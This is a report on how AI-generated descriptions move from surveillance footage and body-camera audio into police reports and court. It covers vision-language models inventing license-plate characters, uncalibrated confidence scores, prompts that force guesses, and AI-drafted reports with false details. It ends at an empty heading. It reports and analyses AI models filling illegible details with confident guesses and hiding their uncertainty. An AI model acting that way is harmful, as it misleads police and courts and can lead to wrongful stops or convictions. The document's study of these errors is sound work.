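# Evidentiary standards for AI-generated descriptions in surveillance and criminal investigation

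## The path of an AI description from camera to courtroom

An AI description is text that an artificial intelligence system produces about a recording, an image or a set of records. Police forces increasingly use these descriptions. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) reports that in New Jersey, detectives in one county used AI to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, AI-powered cameras track pedestrians and drivers through Trenton, and officers in several towns rely on AI to draft incident reports.

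Investigations often depend on a few identifiers, which are details such as a license plate, name, time or place that single out a person, vehicle or moment. An AI system can write a fluent sentence containing such a detail whether or not the source supports it, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the detail is right. Evidentiary standards are the rules and professional practices that determine how good information must be before police may act on it or a court may convict on it. Most of them predate this technology, and they generally assume that a person saw, heard or read the thing in question.

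### Four kinds of tool

A plate reader (also known as ALPR or ANPR) photographs passing vehicles, turns each number plate into a string of characters and compares the string with a hot list of plates that police want to find. It outputs the characters, a time and a place. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) cites marketing material in which Flock Safety, the leading US supplier, reports more than 20 billion readings a month. Typical mistakes are misread characters, such as 0 for O or 2 for 7.

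A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames plus a text prompt and answers in text. Stanley (2025) explains in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* that earlier video software could find only a narrow set of objects that its makers had laboriously trained it to recognize. A VLM accepts requests in everyday language about almost anything in the picture. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) describe a VLM tool they built for police footage. It takes one frame from each second of video, prompts the VLM with a question about the frame, such as whether it shows fighting, and sorts the answers into Yes, No and Unclear. An officer then looks at the highest-scoring Yes frames.

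The researchers also checked 5,909 frames by hand. The false positive rate, meaning the share of frames without recognisable crime to which a model answered Yes, ranged from 6% for the most cautious of four models to 82% for the least cautious. The most cautious model also missed about three quarters of the frames that did show the crime. All four were small open models, two from 2023, and the researchers did not ask them about plates, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current systems. But the differences between the models show that the label "VLM" is little evidence of a product's reliability.

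Report-drafting tools use a language model to write an officer's account of an incident. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes three ways to give these tools information: the officer types in facts, answers questions aloud, or uploads a body-camera recording. Tools that use recordings, such as Axon's Draft One, transcribe the audio, and the model turns the transcript into a narrative. Some products also analyse the video. The AI's unedited text is the first draft, which the officer edits and signs.

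An investigative assistant searches and summarises records that police already hold and answers detectives' questions about them. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 US agencies were in the early stages of adopting one such product, Longeye.

These tools are merging. *BLPR* (2026) describes a plate reader that sends difficult plates to a VLM. Flock's FreeForm lets users search both video and plate data in plain language. The vendor VIDIZMO advertises software that detects plates in body-camera footage, writes scene descriptions, and lets lawyers query all of this material in plain language. A lawyer who asks such a system about a car may be reading a generated summary of a generated description, two steps removed from the original recording.

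### A blurred plate

An invented example helps distinguish the possible errors. A shop's camera records a robbery at night, and one frame shows the getaway car from behind. Plates in this state have three letters and four digits. Four of the seven characters are legible, in the pattern K?R 4??1. An officer gives the frame to a VLM and asks it to describe the car. The VLM outputs "dark sedan, plate KMR 4271", and the officer copies this into a report.

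The M, the 2 and the 7 are fabricated identifiers, meaning details in AI output that the source does not show or cannot settle. With one letter and two digits missing, 26 × 10 × 10 = 2,600 plates fit the frame if the state issues every combination, and the report gives only one of them. Even if the getaway car's plate turns out to be KMR 4271, the three characters were fabricated, because the frame gave no grounds for choosing them. "Fabricated" does not imply intent here. Deliberate forgery is a separate matter. The OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) records a criminal investigation into an officer in Derbyshire, England, over alleged forgery of that kind.

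A misread is a wrong reading of a detail that the source does show. If the VLM had reported the plate's last character as 7 when the frame plainly shows a 1, anyone who opened the frame could have corrected it. Checking the frame helps much less with the invented M, because a reviewer sees a smudge that could be an M, finds nothing to contradict the report, and may take that as confirmation.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between two kinds of VLM error: "invention", the mention of things that are not in the image, and the misreading of text that is in the image. A made-up character on a real but illegible plate does not fit clearly into either category, so the test used here is whether the source can settle the detail. Software for detecting such errors is still imprecise. In a contest among 27 teams, the best systems' markings of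 wrong passages had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of human annotators, and 0.46 when the systems also had to name the type of error.

The VLM could also have abstained, meaning it could have answered that the detail cannot be read or known. Abstention can be partial, and the right output here would have been "K?R 4??1, three characters illegible." That would still be a useful investigative lead, which is information that justifies further inquiry without itself proving identity or guilt. Police could look up the 2,600 possible plates in the vehicle register and narrow them to those on dark sedans.

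Models do not reliably abstain unless prompted to. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude on a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, blurring it step by step. On the sharp image, the model named the correct bridge with a stated confidence of 90%. At the fourth level of blur, it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy with a stated confidence of 75%. Instructions can make this worse. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) describes a system that reads plates from video. Its prompt instructs the VLM to "predict at least six characters", which rules out a partial reading such as K?R 4??1.

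Models make fewer errors when they are trained or allowed to decline to answer. In *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a small model trained to refuse when parts of a document were illegible scored about 28 percentage points higher than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on avoiding invented answers. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) found that a VLM that could reject ambiguous images was almost perfectly accurate on the ones it did classify. But abstention can also cause a model to miss crimes. With one phrasing of the question, a model that Cavasin and colleagues tested answered "uncertain" on 80% of frames and found only 17% of those that showed a crime. A police force that wants leads will notice the lack of them straight away, while a fabricated license plate harms someone outside the force.

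### From alert to trial

The table traces the license plate in the officer's report through the stages of an American case, though real cases skip some stages or take them in a different order.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software flags the frame, or a later sighting of KMR 4271 | No legal standard; a threshold in the software |
| Report | The officer signs the account | No standard of proof; the officer vouches for its accuracy |
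| Intelligence file | An analyst links the plate's owner to the robbery | Reasonable suspicion, for shared databases that run on certain federal funds; otherwise mostly agency policy |
| Stop | A patrol pulls the owner over | Reasonable suspicion: specific facts pointing to a crime, more than a hunch |
| Warrant | An officer swears to the plate before a judge | Probable cause: a fair probability that the search will find evidence, or that the person committed the crime |
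| Charge | A prosecutor files the case | Probable cause; in England and Wales, a realistic prospect of conviction |
| Plea | The owner pleads guilty to a lesser offence | A knowing and voluntary plea, in federal court with some factual basis |
| Trial | A jury hears the evidence | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

An arrest without a warrant also requires probable cause.

Few outsiders ever see the threshold used at the alert stage. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) points out that a lower threshold produces more alerts and more mistaken identifications, that a higher one misses more threats, and that developers build the choice into the code. In VESSI, the software records the probability of the likeliest next word or word fragment at each step of the model's short answer, then averages these probabilities to get a confidence score. The cut-off is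 the tenth-highest score among a model's Yes answers. A high score means that the model's wording was close to settled. Cavasin and colleagues say that it is not the probability that a crime occurred, though an officer might read it that way.

The standards mostly get stricter further down the table, but a standard of proof does not by itself make anyone look at the frame again. The prosecutor reads KMR 4271 in a signed report and has no particular reason to doubt three of its characters. By then there may be other evidence, some of it found only because the plate led police to the owner. Courts also seldom apply the strictest standard, since most American convictions come from guilty pleas.

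A judge who knows about the AI can intervene earlier. An Arizona judge learned from a disclosure that the arresting officer had used an AI tool for the arrest report, found no probable cause and released the suspect (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The judge did not rule out the case returning to court (ABC News, 2026, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*). Without the disclosure, the judge would have seen what looked like an ordinary police report.

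### What is documented and what is inferred

Misread plates have led to armed stops and arrests. The Institute for Justice, a law firm whose clients are suing two cities over plate readers, searched media reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to innocent people. Its list has since grown to 37. Machines caused about a third of the errors in the original count; in the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted the system's output. The firm has an interest in the result, but it has good reason to call the figure a probable undercount, since nobody keeps a comprehensive record.

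In one recent case, nearly the reverse of the blurred plate, a false match came from missing characters rather than invented ones. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a driver whose plate, 34 10 DTM, resembled a plate reported stolen, 34 03 DTM. The police entry left out the small middle number of the stolen plate, and the camera software failed to register the one on the driver's car, so both plates were read as "34 DTM".

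AI errors have also reached official documents. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1299* concerns an immigration agent who reportedly had ChatGPT write a use-of-force narrative from minimal inputs; a federal judge found that several AI-assisted reports conflicted with video. In England, an intelligence report by West Midlands Police cited a football match that never took place. The chief constable attributed the error to Microsoft's Copilot. Human review does not remove all such errors. Experienced officers in a Carnegie Mellon University exercise missed many of the mistakes planted in prewritten reports, and Fradella and White (2026) warn in *AI is writing police reports* that errors can get in even when officers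 review the text.

Tests also show that VLMs struggle with degraded license plates. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative* (2026), all five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, failed to read three Nigerian plates: one blurred, one dirty and worn, and one dark and at an angle. *LP-LLM* (2026) reports that general-purpose VLMs often give unstable results on blurred plates. Newer models may well do better.

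News and web searches up to early December 2026 found no documented arrest caused by a plate that a VLM invented, and no entry on the Institute for Justice's list fits that description. The full path of KMR 4271 from smudge to courtroom is therefore inferred from steps that researchers, journalists and courts have documented separately. Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction* describes almost the same sequence for defence lawyers: AI enhancement turns a night-time smear into "ABC-123", police find the registered owner, and the report credits an officer's own observation. He calls the scenario common but cites no case in which it happened with a plate.

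It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of reported cases is. VLMs are newer to police work than plate readers, so there may have been few chances for such a case to occur. It would also be unusually hard to notice. When a plate reader misreads a passing car, the plate on the bumper differs from the one on the hot list, and an officer who compares the two can discover the mistake at the roadside. In the case of KMR 4271, the plate on the car matches the report exactly, and the mistake shows only in the original frame, to someone who knows that an AI system supplied the missing characters.

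## How vision-language models misread or invent plates, names and times

Software discards most of what a camera recorded before a VLM describes the footage. It picks a few frames from the video, shrinks them and turns them into numbers, and the model writes its answer from those numbers. A detail such as the M in "KMR 4271" can get lost at any of these steps, and the model can still write a complete plate number without marking the missing character as unreadable.

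### From video to image tokens

Cameras commonly record 30 frames a second, but a VLM usually receives only a small share of them. VESSI, the police footage tool from the previous section, takes one frame per second and asks about each frame separately, so the model has no access to what happened just before or after. The phone-video system in *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* instead ranks the frames by picture quality, crops them to the plate and pastes the best views into one composite image for the VLM.

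Researchers may then resize or compress the images. *LP-LLM* scales every plate image to 448 × 448 pixels. The Nigerian plate test, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative*, compressed its photographs to under 1.8 megabytes because the testing website accepted nothing larger.

An image encoder then cuts the picture into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called an image token. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two of the models tested with VESSI, a patch is 14 pixels on each side. How much detail a plate keeps depends on whether the system finds the plate before or after shrinking the frame. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) uses footage of traffic on a Brazilian road, filmed at 1920 × 1080 pixels, in which the typical distant plate was 49 pixels wide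 and 21 high. If a system shrank such a frame to 448 × 448 before looking for the plate, the plate would be about 11 pixels wide and 9 high. All seven characters could then fit inside a single patch, with less than two pixels of width each.

Cropping the image to the plate first avoids that loss, as does using a model that accepts larger images. But an officer who uploads a whole frame and asks for a description of the car may not know whether the product does either.

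### Writing the answer one token at a time

The language model in a VLM receives the image tokens and the tokens of the prompt. Text tokens are words, pieces of words or short runs of characters. To write its answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here V stands for the image tokens, T for the prompt, and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ for the part of the answer the model has already written. In the simplest setting, software takes the most likely token, adds it to the answer and runs the model again for the next one.

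Suppose each character of the blurred plate K?R 4??1 is one token. After the K, the model might give M a probability of 30%, H 25% and N 20%, with the rest spread over other letters. The software writes M. The reader sees the same M that a 99% probability would have produced, and the text doesn't show that the other letters had a combined probability of 70%. The M then becomes part of the input for the next character.

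The wording of a request also matters, because the prompt T affects every probability in the formula. An officer who asks whether the plate could be KMR 4271 may make that answer more likely without adding any evidence about the car.

When an image is too unclear to identify a character, the model's probabilities for that character come mostly from the prompt and from patterns in its training data. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, showed the effect of those patterns by editing photographs of signs to change "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". The models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL", although the extra letters were visible.

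The researchers then built a test of 1,730 samples, choosing text with little or no meaning, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Some of the images came from a collection of license plate photographs. In one part, models wrote down the text in the image. In the other, they picked from multiple-choice answers that included lookalikes. People scored 96.8 out of 100, while two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.3 and 43.2. The score combines missed words with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much text the models invented.

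Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two smaller models. A language model processes tokens in a stack of layers, each of which gives some tokens more weight than others; this weighting is called attention. For each misreading, they measured how strongly each layer favoured the wrong token over the right one, and how much of its attention went to the part of the image containing the text. Layers that gave the text less attention tended to favour the wrong token more, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80.

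A correlation like that could have other causes, but they also tested the explanation with an intervention. They found the layer with the most attention on the text and mixed a tenth of its internal state into the model's final layer. The score of a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL rose from 48.3 to 53.8, which supports the explanation but still leaves the model far below human readers. They also tried showing the model its own answer and telling it to check the image again, which raised the score only from 48.3 to 48.5. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure about a plate is therefore no substitute for an officer looking at the frame.

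### Why plates are harder than words

Ordinary words contain more letters than a reader needs to identify them. Someone who sees "M?TEL" above a row of parked cars can reasonably fill in the O because hardly any other word fits. In the invented state whose plates have three letters and four digits, 26³ × 10⁴ = 175,760,000 plates are possible. Changing any one character produces another valid plate, so a reader can infer almost nothing about the missing characters from the visible ones.

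The plate format can settle whether a round shape in the first position is the letter O or the digit 0, but not whether a smudge in the fifth position is a 2 or an 8.

Names are easier to predict than plates but harder than ordinary words. A blurred "Sm?th" on an identity card is more often Smith than Smyth, so guessing the common spelling will usually be right, but it will be wrong for people named Smyth. The MMOTEL result suggests that a model could also replace an unusual name with a familiar one even when every letter is legible.

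Developers often want models to fill gaps from learned patterns. *LP-LLM* presents it as an advantage that its language model can infer characters when the visual evidence is partly damaged. This may be sensible for a toll operator, because an unreadable plate means a lost payment and the driver can contest a wrong bill. In a robbery investigation, however, the inferred character looks like one the camera recorded.

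### Forced answers

Some systems make the problem worse by giving the model no way to mark text as illegible. For example, the prompt in *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* includes the instruction to "predict at least six characters", which would make a model invent at least two characters for a plate legible only as K?R 4??1. The prompt also restricts the answer to a data field containing the plate, so the model can't add a note about illegible characters.

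The same prompt includes the output of an older text-reading program and allows the VLM to use it, so a wrong guess by that program can mislead the VLM too. The system also requires the VLM to choose the car's make and model from a list. In one published example, the VLM read the plate correctly but misidentified a Volvo XC60 as an XC90. A second look at a reference photograph improved make and model recognition by about six percentage points on average, but the VLM still had to choose from the list.

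Scoring rules can push in the same direction. The Nigerian test had a better prompt, which asked for whatever characters were visible and for an empty answer if there was no plate. It then scored the answers by character error rate, which is

(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong characters, D the number of missing ones, I the number of extra ones and N the length of the true plate. A missing character costs as much as a wrong one. Suppose the getaway car's real plate is KHR 4861. The honest partial answer KR41 omits three of seven characters and scores 3/7, or 43%. The invented KMR 4271 gets three characters wrong and also scores 43%. If one of the three guesses happens to be right, the error rate falls to 29%. On this measure a guess never does worse than a blank and sometimes does better, so a developer who tunes a product to it will tend to get a product that guesses. Whole-plate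 accuracy, the other common measure, gives no credit for a partial reading either.

The scoring in the Nigerian test doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that makes up eight characters. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision came last, with 55 complete failures on 88 images. It often found the plate and then answered that it couldn't extract the text, which the researchers counted as a failure. Some of these refusals were surely mistakes, since other models read many of the same plates.

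*Seeing is Believing?* rewards models for leaving unrecognisable characters blank. Researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, assembled 400 test images of identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, some of them synthetic, and damaged parts of the text with blur or obstructions. They classed each character as clearly legible, damaged but still recognisable to a person, or unrecognisable. The correct answer includes the characters in the first two groups and leaves a space for each unrecognisable one.

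GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters scored 58.1 after being trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which gave higher rewards to answers that respected the three groups. On the identity cards, the part closest to police work, the gap was smaller, with the trained Qwen model scoring 53.8 and GPT-4o 39.3.

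These scores need careful interpretation because they measure how closely an answer string resembles the correct one and don't count invented characters. A model that filled all three gaps in K?R 4??1 would still match four of the seven positions and score 57%. Oddly, GPT-4o did worse on clear characters than on damaged ones. This suggests that some of its low score reflects trouble with the required answer format, which the smaller model had been trained to use. The results table also has identical figures for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

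The training did little harm to the model's reading of undamaged text, which is a more useful result for police buyers. On three standard sets, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, against 181, 181 and 182 for the original. It seems a model can learn to leave blanks without becoming worse at reading.

### Sharper pictures with borrowed detail

Someone may try to sharpen a blurred plate with super-resolution software before giving it to a VLM. The software makes a small image larger and clearer by adding detail the camera never recorded, based on patterns in its training images.

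Nascimento and colleagues, one of whom works for the Brazilian Federal Police, tested how well this works on real footage. They followed vehicles along the road and saved five distant and five close images of the plate for each of 10,000 vehicle tracks. They used the close images to determine the correct characters on each plate. They then ran specialised plate-reading software, which is not a VLM, on distant images from 4,005 tracks, with and without enhancing the images.

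The software read 2.2% of the distant plates in full without enhancement and 29.9% with the best of five enhancement programs. This rose to 42.3% when the researchers enhanced five distant images of each plate and took a vote on each character. The software read 85.2% of the plates in full from the original close images.

Enhancement helps software use faint patterns that the camera recorded, but about 70% of the single enhanced images still produced at least one wrong character. In the published examples, a W came out as a K, a B as an R or an H, and an M as an H. The program behind the 29.9% figure was trained with a penalty for mixing up letters and digits, which pushes its images toward well-formed plates, so a wrong result may look as orderly as a right one.

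Combining several frames is a better idea than enhancing one, because each additional frame contains information the camera recorded. Most studies test enhancement on clean images that researchers have blurred artificially, which can make it look far better than it is. One of the five programs reached 93.9% on artificial images in its developers' own test, but only 19.6% of the plates it enhanced from the Brazilian footage were fully readable.

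The researchers point out that a partly correct reading can still narrow a search, and 77.1% of the single enhanced images gave at least five correct characters out of seven. These readings are less useful because the output doesn't mark which characters are correct. For a plate with three letters and four digits, 5,173 plates differ from a given reading in at most two characters. A partial reading that marks the unreadable characters, such as K?R 4??1, leaves only 2,600 candidates despite having three gaps, because the positions of the gaps are known.

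Enhancement also weakens the simplest check on a VLM, which is to compare its answer with the image. If a detective gives the model an enhanced image and then checks the answer against that same image, the two may agree even when the answer is wrong. For example, the enhancement software may have turned an M into an H, which the model then read correctly.

### How a time goes wrong

Sampling limits how precisely a system can time an event. At one frame per second, the first frame that shows a punch can come up to a second after the punch began. With 16 frames spread evenly over a ten-minute clip, the gap between frames is 40 seconds. Short events may also fall between frames. If an event is visible for d seconds and the system takes a frame every Δ seconds, where d is smaller than Δ, the chance of catching it is d/Δ. At one frame per second, something visible for a fifth of a second has a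 one in five chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

The VESSI results are consistent with this. The decisive moment in a shooting is often very short, and all four models tested by Cavasin and colleagues flagged a smaller share of shooting videos than of any other category. Qwen2.5-VL answered Yes to at least one frame in only 23% of them. Poor picture quality or events outside the camera's view could also have contributed.

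Converting video time to clock time is another source of error. VESSI records each frame's time in seconds from the start of the video. To turn "second 312" into a time of day, someone must know when the recording began and whether the camera's clock was right. In a model's description, "at 21:17" looks the same whether the model took the time from a clock in the picture, took it from a file label in the prompt or invented it.

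On-screen clocks pose much the same problem as plates because their digits are small and the surrounding text doesn't reveal which digit is right. Reading 17:40 as 11:40 moves an event by six hours, enough to destroy a true alibi or support a false one. An automatic format check would accept either reading because both are valid times. The plate tests didn't cover on-screen clocks, and how often VLMs misread them in surveillance footage is still unknown. Frozen frames, which Cavasin and colleagues encountered in their footage, can also cause errors because the visible clock can stop while the recording continues.

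### From characters to whole plates

A vendor may advertise accuracy per character, but a plate is only useful if every character is right. If a system reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a seven-character plate correctly with probability

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93

About one plate in 15 then contains a mistake. At 95% per character, only 70% of plates come out right.

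Real errors are not fully independent, since blur or glare usually affects several characters at once. For the same average accuracy per character, this clustering means fewer plates with errors but more errors on each of them. Still, the results for the close images from Brazil are near what independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, the 85.2% whole-plate accuracy would correspond to about 97.7% per character, and 99.0% of plates would have at least six correct characters, compared with the 98.5% measured.

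Published tests of whole plates give very different results, mainly because the images differ so much.

| Test | Images | Software | Read entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild*, Texas | 24 phone videos | GPT-4o, one query | 20 (83%) |
| *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild*, Brazil | 59 vehicles filmed from a moving car | GPT-4o, one query | 49 (83%) |
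| *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative* | 88 difficult photographs | Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of five | 37 (42%) |
| *LP-LLM* | 2,000 badly blurred plates | Qwen3-VL, unmodified | 62.1% |
| *LP-LLM* | the same 2,000 | Qwen3-VL, adapted to plates | 89.4% |
| Nascimento and colleagues | 4,005 distant plates | Specialised plate reader | 2.2% |

The first two rows rest on very few plates. One of the errors in those rows was a clear misread, STH 0080 for STM 0080, and the same confusion of M and H appeared in the enhanced Brazilian images. The Nigerian sample is also small, and its researchers deliberately chose hard cases. Of its 88 photographs, 28 contained more than one plate, and a perfect score required reading all of them correctly. The five models tested date from 2024 and 2025. The study's table and text conflict over which of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet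 had 30 perfect readings and which had 21, so the ranking of those two means little.

*LP-LLM*, from January 2026, uses the largest set of blurred plates on which a VLM has been tested. It adds a component to Qwen3-VL with one slot for each character position and fine-tunes the model on plates. These changes raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, which is strong evidence that a specialised product can do far better than a general chatbot. An older general model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 76.8% on the same kind of plates, well above the unmodified Qwen3-VL, so prompts and settings may matter as much as a model's age. Even the adapted model got about one plate in ten wrong, and the paper does not separately report how often it should have left a character blank.

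### What VESSI measured

An alert often comes before anyone asks about a plate, and it determines which frames an officer looks at. The VESSI study, from October 2026, is the most detailed test of this step on crime footage. Cavasin and colleagues used 950 videos in 13 categories, from burglary to arson, totalling almost 34 hours. They asked four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, whether a frame showed the crime in question, wording the question in three ways. The simplest version was direct ("Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?"). The hardest was whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that the frame depicted fighting-like behaviour or its consequences.

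The crime was recognisable in 2,342 of the 5,909 hand-checked frames, which came from five videos in each category. The models were also run on 50 ordinary videos showing none of the 13 crimes, and asked about every category for each video.

| Model | Yes on frames that showed the crime | Yes on frames that did not | Yes on ordinary footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% | 0.07% |
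| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% | 17.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% | 41.9% |

InstructBLIP found nearly every crime because it answered Yes to nearly everything. In the hand-checked sample, about 40% of all frames showed the crime, compared with about 43% of the frames that InstructBLIP flagged, so a Yes from it barely raised the likelihood that a frame showed the crime. About 72% of the frames that Qwen2.5-VL flagged showed the crime, but that model missed three in four of the frames showing it.

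Qwen2.5-VL's false positive rate was about 90 times higher in the crime videos (6.4%) than in the ordinary ones (0.07%). The likely reason is that frames from just before or after a robbery look a lot like the robbery itself, while a question about arson in a quiet corridor is easy. If 100 out of 100,000 frames showed a crime and the model answered one question about each frame, it would produce about 25 correct alerts, along with about 70 false ones at the lower rate or 6,400 at the higher rate. A city that watches mostly empty streets will probably be closer to the lower rate, and a detective searching footage from a busy bar at closing time may be closer to the higher one.

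Two of the six authors, including the lead author, work for CY4GATE, an Italian security company. They therefore have a commercial interest, although the published error rates would make poor advertising and the code is public. A more important limit is that the study used only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't directly measure how often these models invent a plate, a name or a time.

A smaller study, *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions about alerts. One of its authors works at the Dutch National Policelab AI. Four small open models described video clips in words, and a separate text classifier judged from each description whether there was a fight. The classifier was right 82% to 86% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. In a related test on a wider range of crimes, adding worked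 examples to the prompt improved accuracy on average but also tended to produce more false alarms.

Benschop and colleagues then blurred the faces in the fight videos to protect privacy. All four models wrongly reported violence more often, with false positives rising by 2 to 10.5 percentage points.

### What a confidence score measures

Many products attach a confidence score to their output, and a reader may take 0.93 to mean a 93% chance of being right. As a formula, the VESSI score described earlier is

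ζ = (1/𝒯) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m𝒯)

where 𝒯 is the number of tokens in the answer, usually five or fewer, and each m is the probability of the likeliest token at that step. Nothing in the formula compares the answer with the truth.

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being correct only if the score has been calibrated, which means collecting many answers with scores near 0.8 and checking by hand whether about 80% are correct. Cavasin and colleagues state that their scores are not calibrated and use them only to rank alerts. The scores are also hard to compare between models. In their published examples, InstructBLIP scored 0.85 on a fire it had correctly identified and LLaVA scored 0.79 on a real robbery, but a Yes from InstructBLIP is much weaker evidence. Because the cut-off depends only on a model's own Yes answers, a model that answers Yes at least ten times always produces a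 shortlist, even if all of those answers are wrong.

Averaging would be especially misleading for a plate. Suppose that in the KMR 4271 example, with one token per character, the model gives 0.99 to each of the four legible characters, 0.30 to the M and 0.35 to both the 2 and the 7. The average is 0.71, which looks fairly high, but the probability the model assigns to the whole string is the product of the seven numbers, about 0.035. Software that displays 71% next to this plate hides the low scores for the M, the 2 and the 7. A score for each character would show which ones are uncertain, but those scores would also need calibration before anyone could treat them as chances of being right.

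Confidence that a model states in words is no safer, as the confident wrong answer about the blurred bridge in Kyoto showed.

### How far newer models change this

Most of the models in these tests are old as of late 2026, and the newest general model in the plate tests, Qwen3-VL, came out in 2025. Current leading models may well make fewer reading errors, but none of these plate tests measured how often a model leaves a character blank when the image is too unclear to read it. A newer model could score well on legible plates and still report a letter where the frame shows only a smudge.

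Repeating a query can expose some guesses. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* queried each model three times about the same plate and counted the result as correct if any answer was right. MiniCPM-V, a small model, went from 17 correct plates out of 59 to 32, so its answer must have changed between queries on many of them. The researchers could pick out the right answer because they already knew the plate, which a detective does not. Three different readings of one frame would still show the detective that the model is guessing. Three identical readings are much less informative, since the same learned pattern can produce the same wrong letter every time.

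## How AI drafts police reports and whether officers catch the errors

Prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers usually learn about an incident from the police report, which is often the only official record of it. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that these reports shape decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. Officers wrote the reports themselves for over a century, but hundreds of US police departments now use Draft One, an AI report-drafting tool from the body-camera maker Axon.

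Axon said in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, "ensuring both accuracy and accountability". This review can ensure accuracy only if officers notice the errors in a draft.

### From body-camera audio to a signed report

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how Axon's Draft One works. After an incident, the software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera, and the officer enters basic facts such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. Draft One sends the transcript and these facts, with Axon's instructions, to a language model, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's narrative follows a standard order: date, time and officer, then the background, what the officer did, how the suspect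 reacted, and the grounds for suspicion or probable cause. A sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, told 404 Media that a draft is ready within about five minutes.

Where the transcript lacks a detail, the draft contains a placeholder for it. The officer fills in the placeholders, edits the text and signs the report, acknowledging that AI wrote the draft and confirming under oath that the report is accurate.

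A placeholder lets the model abstain from supplying a detail. The Texas sheriff's office said that placeholders help stop the system from "guessing details it cannot verify". But they only help when the model treats a detail as missing. If the software transcribes a name incorrectly or the model misinterprets a sentence, the error appears in the draft as an ordinary statement, with no gap to alert the officer.

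Axon's instructions to the model could affect how often that happens. Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, points out in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that a report depends on the transcript, the vendor's instructions and the model, and that vendors hide the instructions even from the police departments that use their products. The plate-reading prompt that demanded at least six characters shows how much one instruction can matter. Officers can't check whether Draft One's instructions contain anything similar.

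Axon built Draft One to use audio, not video. The company also experimented with software that would describe what the camera showed, but soon decided it wasn't ready, according to Fortune (2024). Truleo's rival product, Field Notes, could not use video either, according to the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department. Other tools can analyze video, which the trade site Police1 lists among the functions of automated report writing. It is unclear whether Axon's newer product, Form One, can do this, or whether Code Four, from the startup of the same name, can.

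With an audio-only tool, a plate number gets into the draft only if someone says it near the microphone. Suppose an officer watches the shop's footage of the getaway car and says, "K, something, R, four, two digits I can't make out, then a one." A good transcript preserves the uncertainty, and the model must then keep it in the report. But if the officer reads aloud the VLM's answer, "KMR 4271", Draft One receives a clear and complete plate number. The report can then contain three characters that the VLM fabricated, even though Draft One made no mistake.

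The software also misses whatever the officer sees but doesn't mention. The digital rights group EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, ran into this problem during a three-month trial of Draft One and decided not to keep it. In Manchester, New Hampshire, where Adams and colleagues tested the tool, officers learned in training to describe their actions and observations out loud. That improves the drafts but isn't always practical. For example, an officer may not want to say in front of a suspect that the man is sweating and keeps glancing at the door.

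### Errors from the absurd to the plausible

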